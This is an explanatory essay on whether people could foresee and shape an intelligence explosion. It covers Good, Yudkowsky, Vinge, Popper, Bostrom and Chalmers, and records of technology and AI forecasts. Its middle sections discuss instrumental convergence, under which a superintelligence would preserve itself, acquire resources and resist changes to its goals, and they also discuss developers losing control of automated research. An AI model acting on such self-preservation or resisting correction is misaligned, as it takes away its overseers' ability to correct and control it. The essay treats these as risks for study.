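# Will people foresee and understand an intelligence explosion in time to shape it?

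## What is an intelligence explosion, and what would it take to shape one?

An intelligence explosion is a self-reinforcing acceleration in which years of AI progress fit into months or less. It would happen through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which build better ones in turn. People who expect an explosion often expect it to lead to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. The idea of an intelligence explosion is more than sixty years old, but nobody has seen one happen. Sceptics include the futurist Naam, who wrote *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026).

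### Good's argument

I. J. Good was a British statistician who worked with Alan Turing on German ciphers during the Second World War. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass any person, however clever, at all intellectual activities. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people ever had. Good wrote that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, that human intelligence would fall far behind, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make.

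He left implicit that the process repeats, as Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. The first machine designs a second, the second designs a third, and each is better than its predecessor at designing the next.

Good added that the machine would be the last necessary invention only if it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, complains that people who quote the passage nearly always drop these words. They matter because Good expected the builders to have to ask the machine how to control it, which means trusting its answer when they could no longer check it.

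The word "unquestionably" is too strong, because a machine that can design a better machine need not set off a runaway process. The gains may shrink from one round to the next. Suppose the first redesign adds 10 points on some scale of ability and each later one adds half as much as the one before. The total gain approaches 20 points, and progress effectively stops. If each redesign instead adds one and a half times as much as the last, the tenth alone adds more than 380 points. Both cases involve AI improving AI. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a feedback loop "supplies no growth law by itself", and shortages of chips, energy or data could limit this one.

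*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) explains an intelligence explosion by analogy with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started up in Chicago in 1942. A nuclear chain reaction dies away if k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron goes on to release, is below one, and grows if k is above one. For AI, k would be the amount of further improvement that each improvement produces. Yudkowsky sketched three cases. If k is well below one, the result is a "fizzle", and life goes on much as before. If k is slightly above one, there is a "combustion", in which the economy speeds up disruptively, but over a period that gives people some chance to react. An explosion requires both that k be well above one and that each improvement lead quickly to the next.

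That wait matters as much as the number does. Fermi's pile had a k of only 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes, slowly enough for his team to watch the instruments and shut it down after 28 minutes. The doubling was slow because a small share of the neutrons came out late. Yudkowsky notes that if the neutrons that come out at once had been enough to give the same k, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second. Ord calls the equivalent delay in AI, the time for one trip around the loop, the "generation time". The same gain per round could produce a better model every year or every week, but a legislature would have time to meet between models only at the yearly pace.

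### From one machine to a workforce

Good had a single machine in mind, but people in AI companies today discuss a version in which AI systems do the work of research staff. To develop a new model, researchers choose what to try, write code, run experiments on large numbers of chips, judge the results and train the model itself. Only thousands of people do this work at the frontier. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* explains that a company could run many copies of an AI system able to do it, adding the equivalent of millions of researchers. When the copies produce a better model, the company can replace them with it, improving the whole workforce at once. If the improved workforce then makes the next advance in less time than the old one took to make the last, progress accelerates.

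This version requires less than Good's, because the systems only have to be good at AI research and could be poor at many other things when the acceleration begins. Superintelligence would then be a result of the explosion, whereas Good made it the starting point.

The term "recursive self-improvement" can mislead because people define it differently. Ord uses it for everything from AI that helps a little to AI that does all the work, including cases where the gains only speed progress up or soon peter out. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves the term for a system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy, and states that the company is "not there yet". But Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, has said that recursive self-improvement "in the broadest sense" is already happening, a remark that Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion*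 repeated in March 2026. The two statements are compatible because they use different definitions, but a politician who read both could reasonably think they conflict.

By late 2026 AI was helping to improve AI, with people still involved. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before and tentatively credited AI with most of the current speed-up, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). However, most of the evidence behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is secret. At OpenAI, people still set the research priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system, according to *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026).

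### Five conditions

Shaping an intelligence explosion means making decisions that affect who carries it out, how fast it goes, what checks apply, or whether it happens at all. Ord mentions several possible measures, including monthly limits on capability gains, enforced pauses when systems reach set levels, and bans on some methods. Any such measure has to come during the window for action, the period in which human decisions can still change how an intelligence explosion goes. That window is open now, but it could close well before the explosion ends, for example if developers lost control of the systems doing the research.

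For people to use the window deliberately, five things have to happen.

1. Someone foresees the event.
2. They foresee its consequences, and not only its arrival.
3. Others believe them.
4. People with the power to act understand what the warning means.
5. Those people act before the window closes.

Even very clever people can overlook an intelligence explosion altogether, and Good took the computer pioneer B. V. Bowden as proof. Bowden saw no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man when it was easier to make human brains in the usual way. He had thought about the machine and its cost, but not about what the machine might build.

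The third condition failed, at least in part, in early 2026. Transformer described AI researchers in San Francisco turning sombre at the mention of recursive self-improvement, while the same words in Washington or Westminster were likely to get chuckles and jokes about Skynet, the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films. This is a journalist's impression rather than a survey finding, but it describes people who have heard the warning and are not persuaded by it.

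Action does not automatically follow when a powerful person understands the problem. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September 2026 that no laboratory had solved the problems of aligning and monitoring AI well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. OpenAI was then aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Pachocki justified going on by the need to build defensive systems, but he also called for slowdowns and binding rules. His case suggests that one person's understanding, even at the top of a leading company, may change very little while competitors carry on.

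Someone can foresee an intelligence explosion without understanding what it would do. In an invented example, a statistician in a labour ministry calculates in March that the country's largest AI company will hand almost all its research to its own systems by the following January. She is right to the month, but in her memo she asks only for money to retrain the company's researchers, who will need new jobs.

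Suppose an adviser at a government ministry writes a memo warning that by next summer an AI company will own systems able to break into any bank or ministry in the country, and that no human will have checked what those systems built into their successors. Even if he is right on both counts, the cabinet might dismiss the warning because the same ministry once predicted mass unemployment from self-driving lorries and none came. If the cabinet believes him, the finance minister might still misunderstand the memo, conclude that a national champion is about to pull ahead of its foreign rivals, and raise her revenue estimate. If she does understand it, the government might draft a law allowing an inspector to halt the company's training runs. But if the draft goes to committee in October and parliament passes it in May, the company's own staff may no longer be able to tell the inspector which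 runs matter by the time he arrives.

The five conditions are less likely to hold together than any one of them is alone. If each had a four-in-five chance of holding once the previous one held, all five would hold about one time in three (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Those numbers are made up, and the real situation is more forgiving and less tidy than the calculation. Many people can issue warnings, so others may succeed where one fails. A head of government who works out the consequences for herself doesn't need anyone to convince her. Some precautions, such as keeping research systems on isolated networks, would help even if the people who ordered them were thinking only of ordinary hackers. Still, whether anyone saw the explosion coming is too easy a test, because someone almost certainly will have.

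### When, whether and with what result

Foresight, as used in the first two conditions, covers at least three separate questions: when an intelligence explosion would begin, how likely it is to happen at all, and what it would do. The answers depend on different facts, and a person can be good at answering one question and very bad at answering another. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar split in its list of what governments need to find out.

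When an intelligence explosion might happen depends on investment, chip supply, what companies choose to pursue and discoveries nobody has made yet. Whether one is likely depends mostly on how fast the gains from each round of improvement shrink. Yudkowsky thought that people probably cannot know when an explosion will come, but that they might establish whether the process is the kind that can explode. Fermi, by contrast, understood what neutrons do inside uranium well enough to calculate that his pile would become self-sustaining between the 56th and 57th layers of uranium bricks. Yudkowsky complained in 2013 that nobody understood intelligence in that way, and thirteen years later informed people still read the evidence very differently. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues from METR's findings that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation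 gives superintelligence within a year. Naam had published his sceptical case six weeks earlier.

People can easily mistake an answer to one of the three questions for an answer to all of them. In March 2026 Transformer reported that Cotra saw a 10 per cent chance of full automation of AI research by the end of the year. Her estimate does not settle whether an explosion would follow, since the gains might fizzle out even with no human researchers involved, or whether the outcome would be good. If full automation has not happened by the end of the year, that will not refute her estimate, because she saw a 90 per cent chance that it would take longer.

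The mistakes also do different kinds of harm. A government that understands the consequences but misjudges the date by five years may have a usable plan too early, which is wasteful, or too late, which could be fatal. If it gets the date right but misjudges the consequences, it will have the wrong plan ready on time, like the labour ministry with its retraining grants. Consequences may also be the hardest of the three to get right, if Vernor Vinge was right that human forecasts fail beyond the singularity, his term for the point where greater-than-human minds drive events.

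Good foresaw some aspects of an intelligence explosion better than others. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) guessed that machines able to design their own improved successors would arrive in 1978, which was badly wrong. He also thought it "odds on" that machine intelligence had no ceiling to stop an explosion, which is still unresolved. His predictions about consequences were early and specific. He expected cheap robots to cause unemployment, and he saw a danger that rival machines would come into conflict unless a single one answered to the United Nations. Three years later he opened his famous paper with the claim that the survival of man depended on building an ultraintelligent machine soon. In 1998, aged 82, he wrote in a short biographical note for an award ceremony that he now suspected the word "survival" should be "extinction", because international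 competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over. Nobody read the note aloud at the ceremony, but Barrat later obtained a copy from Good's former assistant.

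## Can people predict what minds smarter than their own will do?

Early in his career, the mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge tried to write a story about a human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected it, telling him that he couldn't write this story and neither could anyone else. Vinge concluded that extrapolation breaks down once a story contains minds greater than the writer's own, as he recalled in a passage reprinted in Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*. If governments face the same barrier, they cannot foresee what an intelligence explosion would do, even with early warning that it is coming.

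### Vinge's wall

Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, claimed that everyone would face the writer's problem. He predicted that people would have the means to create greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He called the event a singularity because at that point "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules".

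Vinge reasoned by analogy with evolution. Animals adapt to problems about as fast as natural selection allows, but people solve many problems thousands of times faster because they can run through a "what if" in their heads. Vinge expected machines to run such simulations far faster still, and to create even more intelligent machines in even less time. People could then predict what those machines would do about as well as a rabbit can predict what a farmer will do.

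Speed is only part of this. Vinge imagined a mind like a person's running a million times faster, getting through nearly two years of thought in a minute. He called that "weak superhumanity" and thought strong superhumanity would be stranger. A dog's mind running at high speed might live through a thousand years without reaching any human insight, and he suspected that strongly superhuman minds would be beyond people in a similar way.

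He also guessed that the triggering event would be unexpected, "perhaps even to the researchers involved". He pictured one of them protesting that all the earlier models had been catatonic and that the team had only been tweaking some parameters. This guess now looks half right at best, because OpenAI has set a date for an automated AI researcher, so its staff would not be surprised that somebody was trying to build one. They could still be wrong about which model will set off an explosion, or how far it will go.

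Vinge thought the public would accept the idea of the singularity slowly at first and then quickly. Critics of machine intelligence would get favorable coverage for as long as computers were weaker than brains. Then machines would take over higher and higher-level jobs, and radical ideas would spread faster. He estimated that ideas which once took decades to become widely known were already taking about eighteen months, though he admitted that he might just be losing his imagination with age. The idea of the singularity would eventually become commonplace, but its arrival might still be a great surprise, because people can expect an event without knowing when it will happen.

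Vinge did not stick to the strongest version of his claim, that people can know nothing about what follows the singularity. He argued that nobody could prevent it, but that people have "the freedom to establish initial conditions" and so make things go less badly. Without any knowledge of what follows, no set of initial conditions would be a better bet than any other. He partly conceded this difficulty by comparing the situation to starting an avalanche, where the right nudge may not be clear.

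Five years later Vinge softened his claim further. In *Singularity*, an email discussion of the essay, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) reported that Vinge had mostly convinced him that "unknowable" was not meant literally. In the same discussion Vinge (1998) claimed only that superhuman intelligence was a plausible result of continued progress, and that it would bring progress "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. He ranked a very fast takeoff as the most likely scenario and no singularity as the second most likely, though he admitted that betting was foolish. But he still expected a change about as large as the difference between a chimpanzee and a human, not one that people could adjust to as they approached it.

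The weaker claim is much easier to believe, and much less damaging to anyone trying to prepare. Campbell's objection was about fiction, where the writer has to decide exactly what a superhuman character says, whereas a government minister needs to predict broader outcomes, such as whether the electricity will stay on.

### Popper and tomorrow's knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper made an argument against foresight that applies even without superhuman minds. He aimed it at people, especially Marxists, who believed they had found laws that determine the course of history. Mises Wire sets it out in three steps: the growth of human knowledge influences the course of history, nobody can predict that growth by rational methods, and therefore nobody can predict the course of history.

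The argument depends mostly on its middle step, and the case for that step is almost purely logical. Predicting a piece of knowledge in detail means already having it. Someone who in 1850 had predicted the full content of Einstein's 1905 paper on relativity would have discovered relativity in 1850. Popper thought this applied to calculating machines as much as to people, so a superintelligence could not foresee its own later discoveries either.

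An intelligence explosion seems to be the hardest possible case to forecast, because it would consist of extraordinarily fast growth in knowledge. But in a passage quoted in *Can we predict the future course of history?*, Popper allowed that social scientists could still predict that "certain developments will take place under certain conditions". His argument ruled out predictions only to the extent that new knowledge would affect the thing predicted.

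People can also know that they will learn something without knowing what they will learn. When the Human Genome Project began in 1990, its planners did not know the sequence of human DNA, but they expected to have it in about fifteen years. It took thirteen. They could make this forecast because they knew what the sequence would be for and roughly how much work it would take to get it. Popper's argument therefore rules out listing the inventions that an intelligence explosion would produce, but we could still predict that there would be a great many of them. We could also make conditional forecasts, such as what would happen to wages if machines could do nearly all office work for less than people charge.

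### Expecting to lose at chess

Yudkowsky agrees with Vinge that people can't predict the actions of a smarter mind, but denies that the results must be unpredictable too. His standard example is Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match in 1997. If Deep Blue's programmers could have predicted each of its moves, they could have played as well as it did by copying them. So to build a program that played better than they did, they had to give up predicting its moves. But as they made it stronger, they could be more confident that it would win. *Vinge's Principle*, an article on the online AI safety reference Arbital, makes the same point. Arbital uses the term "Vingean uncertainty" for being less sure of what a mind will do but more sure of the result.

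An amateur playing Deep Blue can be almost certain that she will lose, even if she has no idea which moves it will choose. If it always has 20 legal options and she gives each a probability of 5 per cent, her chance of guessing forty of its moves in a row is about one in 10⁵².

Arbital then replaces Deep Blue with an imaginary program called RandomBlue, which picks each move at random using the probabilities that the amateur wrote down. In any given position, her predictions for the two opponents are the same. But she should easily beat RandomBlue, because it chooses legal moves blindly.

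Better knowledge of chess narrows the gap between RandomBlue and Deep Blue but doesn't close it. Suppose a grandmaster predicting Deep Blue's moves gives a total probability of only 5 per cent, on each turn, to moves that are in fact blunders. RandomBlue, which picks moves at random according to his probabilities, will blunder at least once in forty moves about 87 per cent of the time (1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.87). Deep Blue will blunder far less often, because its search would expose most of the bad moves that the grandmaster was unsure about.

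An unexpected move by RandomBlue is therefore probably a poor one, drawn by chance, that improves the human's prospects, whereas Deep Blue has probably found something the human missed when it plays an unexpected move.

Outside chess, too, people often predict an outcome without being able to predict the steps that lead to it. In an essay on Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky imagines a friend driving him to the airport in a city Yudkowsky doesn't know. He can't guess which way the car will turn at any junction, but he knows it will end up at the airport. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) makes the related point that friends who know a person's preferences can often predict that person's choices because they understand the reasons for them.

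All of these predictions depend on knowing the goal. Deep Blue's programmers knew it would try to win because they had designed it to, and Yudkowsky trusts that his friend means to go to the airport. If the friend were planning a kidnapping instead, his driving skill would help him carry it out. The predictions also depend on a record of success, such as Deep Blue's past games, and no such record exists for a superintelligence because nobody has observed one.

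How well people can predict a smarter mind also depends on how simple the setting is. In noughts and crosses, people already know the best play, so even a superintelligence would have no surprising good moves to make. Chess is more complicated, but it still has two players, fixed rules and an agreed definition of winning. The world outside games is much less predictable. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) points out that widespread use of capable AI creates situations that have never existed before, and that people may change their behaviour because they expect a system to predict it. For example, companies whose shares had become "meme stocks" issued more shares to take advantage of the inflated prices. The paper is about machines predicting people, but its argument applies equally to people predicting machines. A single superintelligence facing humanity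 may be somewhat like a chess opponent, but thousands of AI systems responding to one another, to companies and to governments would be much harder to forecast, even for someone who knew each system's goals.

### When nobody knows the goal

Developers today shape AI systems largely by training them, so they cannot look up a system's goal as Deep Blue's programmers could. In *The Superintelligent Will*, philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) offered three other ways to predict what a superintelligence will do. If its designers were competent, it will pursue the goal they intended. If they made it by copying a human brain, it may keep human motives, provided nothing corrupts them. And if nobody knows anything about its final goal, people can still predict some of its behavior from what almost any goal would require.

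The last of these ideas came from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who argued in *The basic AI drives* (2008) that AI systems with harmless goals could still do harm, because intelligent systems would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources unless people designed them carefully. Bostrom named the idea instrumental convergence. For example, a system whose only goal is to calculate the decimals of pi will calculate more of them if it still exists next year, so it has a reason to preserve itself. It will also calculate more if it keeps that goal, so it has a reason to stop anyone changing it. Greater intelligence, better technology and more computers would help too. The system doesn't need to fear death or be greedy for any of this to apply. Bostrom disliked the word "drive" for that reason, remarking that most people fill out their tax returns, but nobody would say they have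 a drive to do it.

A system with a modest goal may not behave modestly. A machine built to make 32 paperclips could go on acquiring resources to recount them again and again, if extra certainty was worth anything to it and checking had no downside.

In one respect this reverses Vinge's argument. A more intelligent system is more likely to notice what its goal requires, so its subgoals become easier to predict even as its methods become harder to predict. Bostrom warned that a superintelligence might pursue these subgoals through plans that nobody would think of, perhaps using physics that nobody has discovered. He also listed exceptions. More intelligence is not always worth having. The sea squirt larva, for example, swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain. Powerful rivals would also complicate predictions in ways that he said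 people did not yet fully understand. An essay on the site of the think tank IEET concludes that convergence makes superintelligent behaviour only "slightly more predictable".

Much depends on that slight gain. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of how people argue about AI risk, found 14 chains of reasoning, from 12 speakers, in which misaligned superintelligence eliminates humanity. That reasoning relies partly on subgoals such as self-preservation and resource acquisition.

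Benson-Tilsen and Soares, in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, found the earlier arguments intuitively compelling but "primarily philosophical", and built formal models to support them. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, also used mathematics but was less convinced. He objects that Bostrom moves too quickly from what would be useful to an agent to what it will pursue. A billion dollars would help Gallow with most of his aims, but he is not trying to become a billionaire, because the attempt would require too much sacrifice and would probably fail. Likewise, a machine whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would be foolish to take over the world's computers first.

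To test the idea, Gallow imagined a superintelligence, Sia, with desires picked at random from all possible desires. If Sia has n options and nothing favours any of them, each has a probability of 1/n. Gallow asked whether rationality alone would make any option more likely than that. He found biases towards keeping her present desires, leaving less to chance and having more choices later, but no general bias towards survival, self-improvement, new technology or resources. The biases he found may also be weak. If Sia had five options, a bias could raise the probability of one from 20 to 25 per cent, and she would still be three times as likely to do something else.

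Random desires are an odd model of a system trained to do a job, and Gallow grants that such a system may well end up wanting to do that job. His result shows that predicting whether a superintelligence would take people's resources requires facts about its desires and circumstances, which the general argument was supposed to make unnecessary. It does not show that a real superintelligence would leave those resources alone. The best-supported prediction is that a system will tend to preserve its goals, since Bostrom and Gallow reach it through different arguments. It is also among the most worrying, because a system with the wrong goals would have a reason to resist correction.

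### Chalmers's premises

In *The Singularity*, David Chalmers (2010) treated the subject as ordinary philosophy, setting out the argument in steps so that opponents would have to say which one they rejected. He used "singularity" to mean an intelligence explosion of the kind Good described. He argued that there would be AI as intelligent as people, then AI more intelligent than anyone, and then superintelligence. Each step holds only "absent defeaters", meaning disasters, a lack of motivation to continue, or active prevention. He thought a lack of motivation was the most likely obstacle. He allowed centuries for human-level AI and decades for each later step, so a forecaster could be wrong about the date by a lifetime without undermining the argument.

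Chalmers asked which abilities would grow in an intelligence explosion, and this is the most useful part of his argument for anyone interested in consequences. An explosion needs some ability that improves itself, such as skill at programming. Other abilities would grow rapidly only if they were correlated with that one. Chalmers thought scientific ability was likelier to be correlated with it than happiness was, and he doubted that wisdom would track intelligence as closely as calculation does. A government that accepts the argument has some reason to expect many new scientific results, but much less reason to expect good advice about how to use them.

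What happened next would depend heavily on what the superintelligence valued. Chalmers wrote that if it valued scientific progress and was neutral about human existence, people could not expect to survive in the long run. Predicting its values raises an old dispute in moral philosophy. David Hume held that reason does not dictate values, which suggests that a system with any level of intelligence could have any goals. Immanuel Kant held that a fully rational being would be moral. If Kant was right, and if intelligence brings rationality with it, then an intelligence explosion might also bring a "morality explosion", and the machines might reject bad values that their builders gave them. Chalmers leaned towards Hume but was not certain, and measuring computing power will not settle the question.

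He sorted the possible futures for humans into four: extinction, isolation from the machines, life as their inferiors, or integration with them, for example by moving human minds onto computers. He did not claim to know which would happen, and he said nobody knew what the world would be like afterwards.

Shanahan (2012), replying to Chalmers, doubted that people could understand smarter minds at all. He took up Ludwig Wittgenstein's remark that if a lion could talk, we could not understand it. Understanding depends on a shared form of life, including biology, values and culture, and an AI that had engineered its own successor would share far less with people than a lion does. This is a serious objection to the hope of knowing what a superintelligence is thinking, but it matters less for predicting what it will do. A zoologist who has no idea what it is like to be a lion can still predict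 that it will go for the slowest zebra, although she relies on having watched many lions.

### The endpoint, the date and the path

Yudkowsky and others conclude from such arguments that it can be easier to foresee where AI is heading than when or how it will get there. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, a page from If Anyone Builds It that accompanies a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, distinguishes easy predictions from hard ones. It gives the example of the physicist Leo Szilard, who could warn of nuclear weapons in 1939 but could not have said that the first would be ready in six years. According to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), people who think that an uncontrolled superintelligence would be incompatible with human life are likewise sure of the disaster but consider its details impossible to predict.

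It is coherent to claim that the endpoint of AI development is easy to predict even though the path is not. A marble dropped into a mixing bowl will end up at the bottom, although nobody can say exactly how it will roll or when it will stop. But if it falls on a crumpled blanket, its resting place depends on where it lands. The claim about AI assumes that development is like the marble in the bowl, with different paths leading to the same endpoint. This requires that progress will not peter out, that developers will keep going, that the systems they build will have lasting goals, and that those goals will clash with human ones. Each of these assumptions is itself a forecast, and at least one is about what people will choose to do.

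Popper's argument is also a problem for pessimists, though people more often use it against optimists. Somebody may discover next year how to give an AI system exactly the goals that its builders intend. Nobody can say today what that discovery would be, so nobody can rule it out by examining current methods. Pessimists can fairly claim only that disaster would follow if developers went ahead with methods like the present ones. That claim is also more useful, because warning people would be pointless if disaster were certain whatever anyone did.

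### What can be foreseen

People can best foresee the consequences that follow from what AI systems could do or would need, whatever methods they used. If an explosion compressed ten years of research into one, safety regulators would face new products far faster than their current procedures can handle, whatever the products were. If AI systems became better than any human team at finding flaws in software, old, unpatched software would become dangerous. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse used this kind of reasoning to list challenges that an intelligence explosion would bring.

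Forecasts about the behaviour of a superintelligence are less reliable. One with lasting goals would probably have reason to keep them, and it would probably win a conflict with people over something they could not share. Whether such a conflict would arise depends on its values. People could infer little about those values from its intelligence alone, unless Kant was right that morality follows from reason.

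People cannot predict particular inventions and plans, or how many AI systems, companies and governments would react to one another. A defence ministry can spread out its bases and protect its communications in case a rival's laboratories suddenly do a decade's work in a year, but it cannot order a countermeasure to a weapon based on physics that nobody has discovered yet.

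## How accurate have forecasts of technology, and of AI itself, been?

Popper's argument doesn't rule out forecasting broad developments. Researchers have partly measured how well people do this by checking how many old forecasts came true. Nearly all the forecasts they checked predicted that some technology would exist, or that a machine would manage some task by a given date. Far fewer predicted how a technology would affect the people living with it, though a government preparing for an intelligence explosion would need those forecasts most.

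### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

In 1967 the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and his colleague Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. For *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, Albright (2002) had eight experts rate each forecast on a five-point scale. About 45 per cent counted as accurate, meaning that their average rating was at least "Okay", the label for a good prediction that had come true. The experts gave high marks to cheap worldwide communications, business computers and satellite broadcasts to homes, and their lowest to human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

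Kahn and Wiener had expected to do much better, writing that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the estimates. They also listed 25 "less likely" innovations, and would have bet on some of these at five to one in favour, a probability of 83 per cent, so they must have been surer still of the main hundred. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, considered whether they meant only that each item had a decent chance, but concluded that they were hugely overconfident. He had no rival forecasts from 1967 to compare with theirs, though, and some items, such as new techniques for keeping fit, were so vague that the judges could hardly agree on them.

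About 80 per cent of the two men's forecasts in computers and communications proved correct, against fewer than half in every other field. Albright explained that falling costs let more people experiment and learn, which kept the trend going. Kay (1998) noticed a similar split in *The future is not what it used to be*. Someone in 1966 who projected forward the pace of change in the years just before would have expected far more change in materials, transport, medicines and lifestyles than happened, and too little only in electronics.

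Albright asked his judges whether an innovation had appeared, and a forecaster can pass that test while knowing very little about the future. His judges counted "pervasive business use of computers" as correct, but a reader in 1967 could not have learned from it what would happen to typists or privacy. Kay gives the example of automated grocery stores, which were technically feasible by 1998 but which shoppers did not want.

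Other scoring exercises have had similar limits. In a study for the US Department of Defense, Carie Mullins examined a larger collection of published technology forecasts and found that those based on measured trends came true more often than those made by other methods. Arb Research, a consultancy, scored the predictions of the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Asimov did best, with roughly half right, and Heinlein did worst. Yet Heinlein made a good forecast about society when he predicted, around 1950, that contraception would transform relations between the sexes.

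In a 2019 review of long-range forecasting, Muehlhauser warned against reading too much into any of these scores. Past forecasters seldom gave probabilities and often used wording that nobody can score. We also don't know how hard their questions were, so a score of 45 per cent could reflect poor forecasting on easy questions or great skill on hard ones.

### Dates for thinking machines

In 1965, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala reviewed 95 dated predictions of human-level AI and found that more than a third put it 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Dates in that range are near enough to interest an audience, but far enough away that forecasters won't soon be shown to be wrong.

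Katja Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts, a research project, instead asked AI researchers when there would be a 50% chance of machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2016 the combined answer was 2061. A separate 2019 survey, described in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), gave 2060, as did the AI Impacts survey of 2022. When AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023, after ChatGPT came out, the combined answer was 2047, thirteen years earlier than in the 2022 survey.

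The same survey's results are a reason to distrust all these dates. When respondents were asked when every occupation would become fully automatable, the answer was 2116. Machines that do every task better and more cheaply could presumably do every job, so the two dates should be close together, but they are 69 years apart. Many respondents probably had no worked-out picture of the future and were reacting to the wording.

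### Forecasting the next few years

Forecasts for 2047 can't be scored yet, but many shorter-range forecasts about AI can. In an early contest, from December 2018 to December 2019, people on the forecasting site Metaculus made 2,700 predictions on 100 questions about AI. *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) reports that their average Brier score was 0.146. The Brier score is the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, so a perfect forecaster would score 0, and someone who answered 50 per cent to every yes-or-no question would score 0.25. The forecasters did fairly well, although many of the questions had not been resolved when the score was published.

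Forecasters did much worse once language models began improving quickly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes contests that the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt ran between 2021 and 2023, in which people predicted AI's scores on benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models. Both AI experts and superforecasters (people with exceptional records on geopolitical questions) underestimated the progress. The forecasters had considered some of the actual scores barely possible.

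The largest study began in 2022, when the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and experts on subjects such as AI, climate and nuclear war. They answered 172 questions, and the outcomes of 38 were known when the institute first scored the forecasts. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which the superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance and the experts 8.6 per cent. Across the olympiad and three language-model benchmarks, the superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and the experts 24.6 per cent.

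These four surprises could be chance, and they are not independent, because one unexpectedly fast trend would produce all of them. But the forecasters overestimated progress in some other technologies. They expected companies to be removing 0.32 million tonnes (the superforecasters' median) or 0.60 million tonnes (the experts') of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. They also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was. Kahn and Wiener's record looks similar, with too much optimism about heavy engineering and too little about electronics.

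Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts did about equally well. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat either of two very crude rules, assuming that nothing changes and extending the current trend. This is partly because many of the questions were about quantities that change slowly or unlikely events that didn't happen. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but no more accurate than extending the trend.

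People who follow AI closely have done better over a single year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scored forecasts from 421 people, most of them recruited through a newsletter and social media. Half of them expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030. The table shows the whole group's median forecasts for the end of 2025.

| What they forecast | Value when asked | Median forecast | Outcome |
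|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended machine-learning problems (1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Fixing real software bugs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Professional hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Extremely hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

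These forecasters predicted two of the five benchmark results almost exactly, underestimated progress on two and overestimated it on one. Those who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected them later. Someone can therefore predict next year's benchmark scores correctly and still be badly wrong about when AI will be capable enough to change the world.

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys AI scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers every month through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a round held between 20 April and 11 May. One question was about the longest software task that AI would complete 80 per cent of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need for it. The figure was then 1.5 hours, and the median expert forecast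 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Less than three weeks after the survey opened, AI had made more than four-fifths of the gain that the median expert expected by the end of the year.

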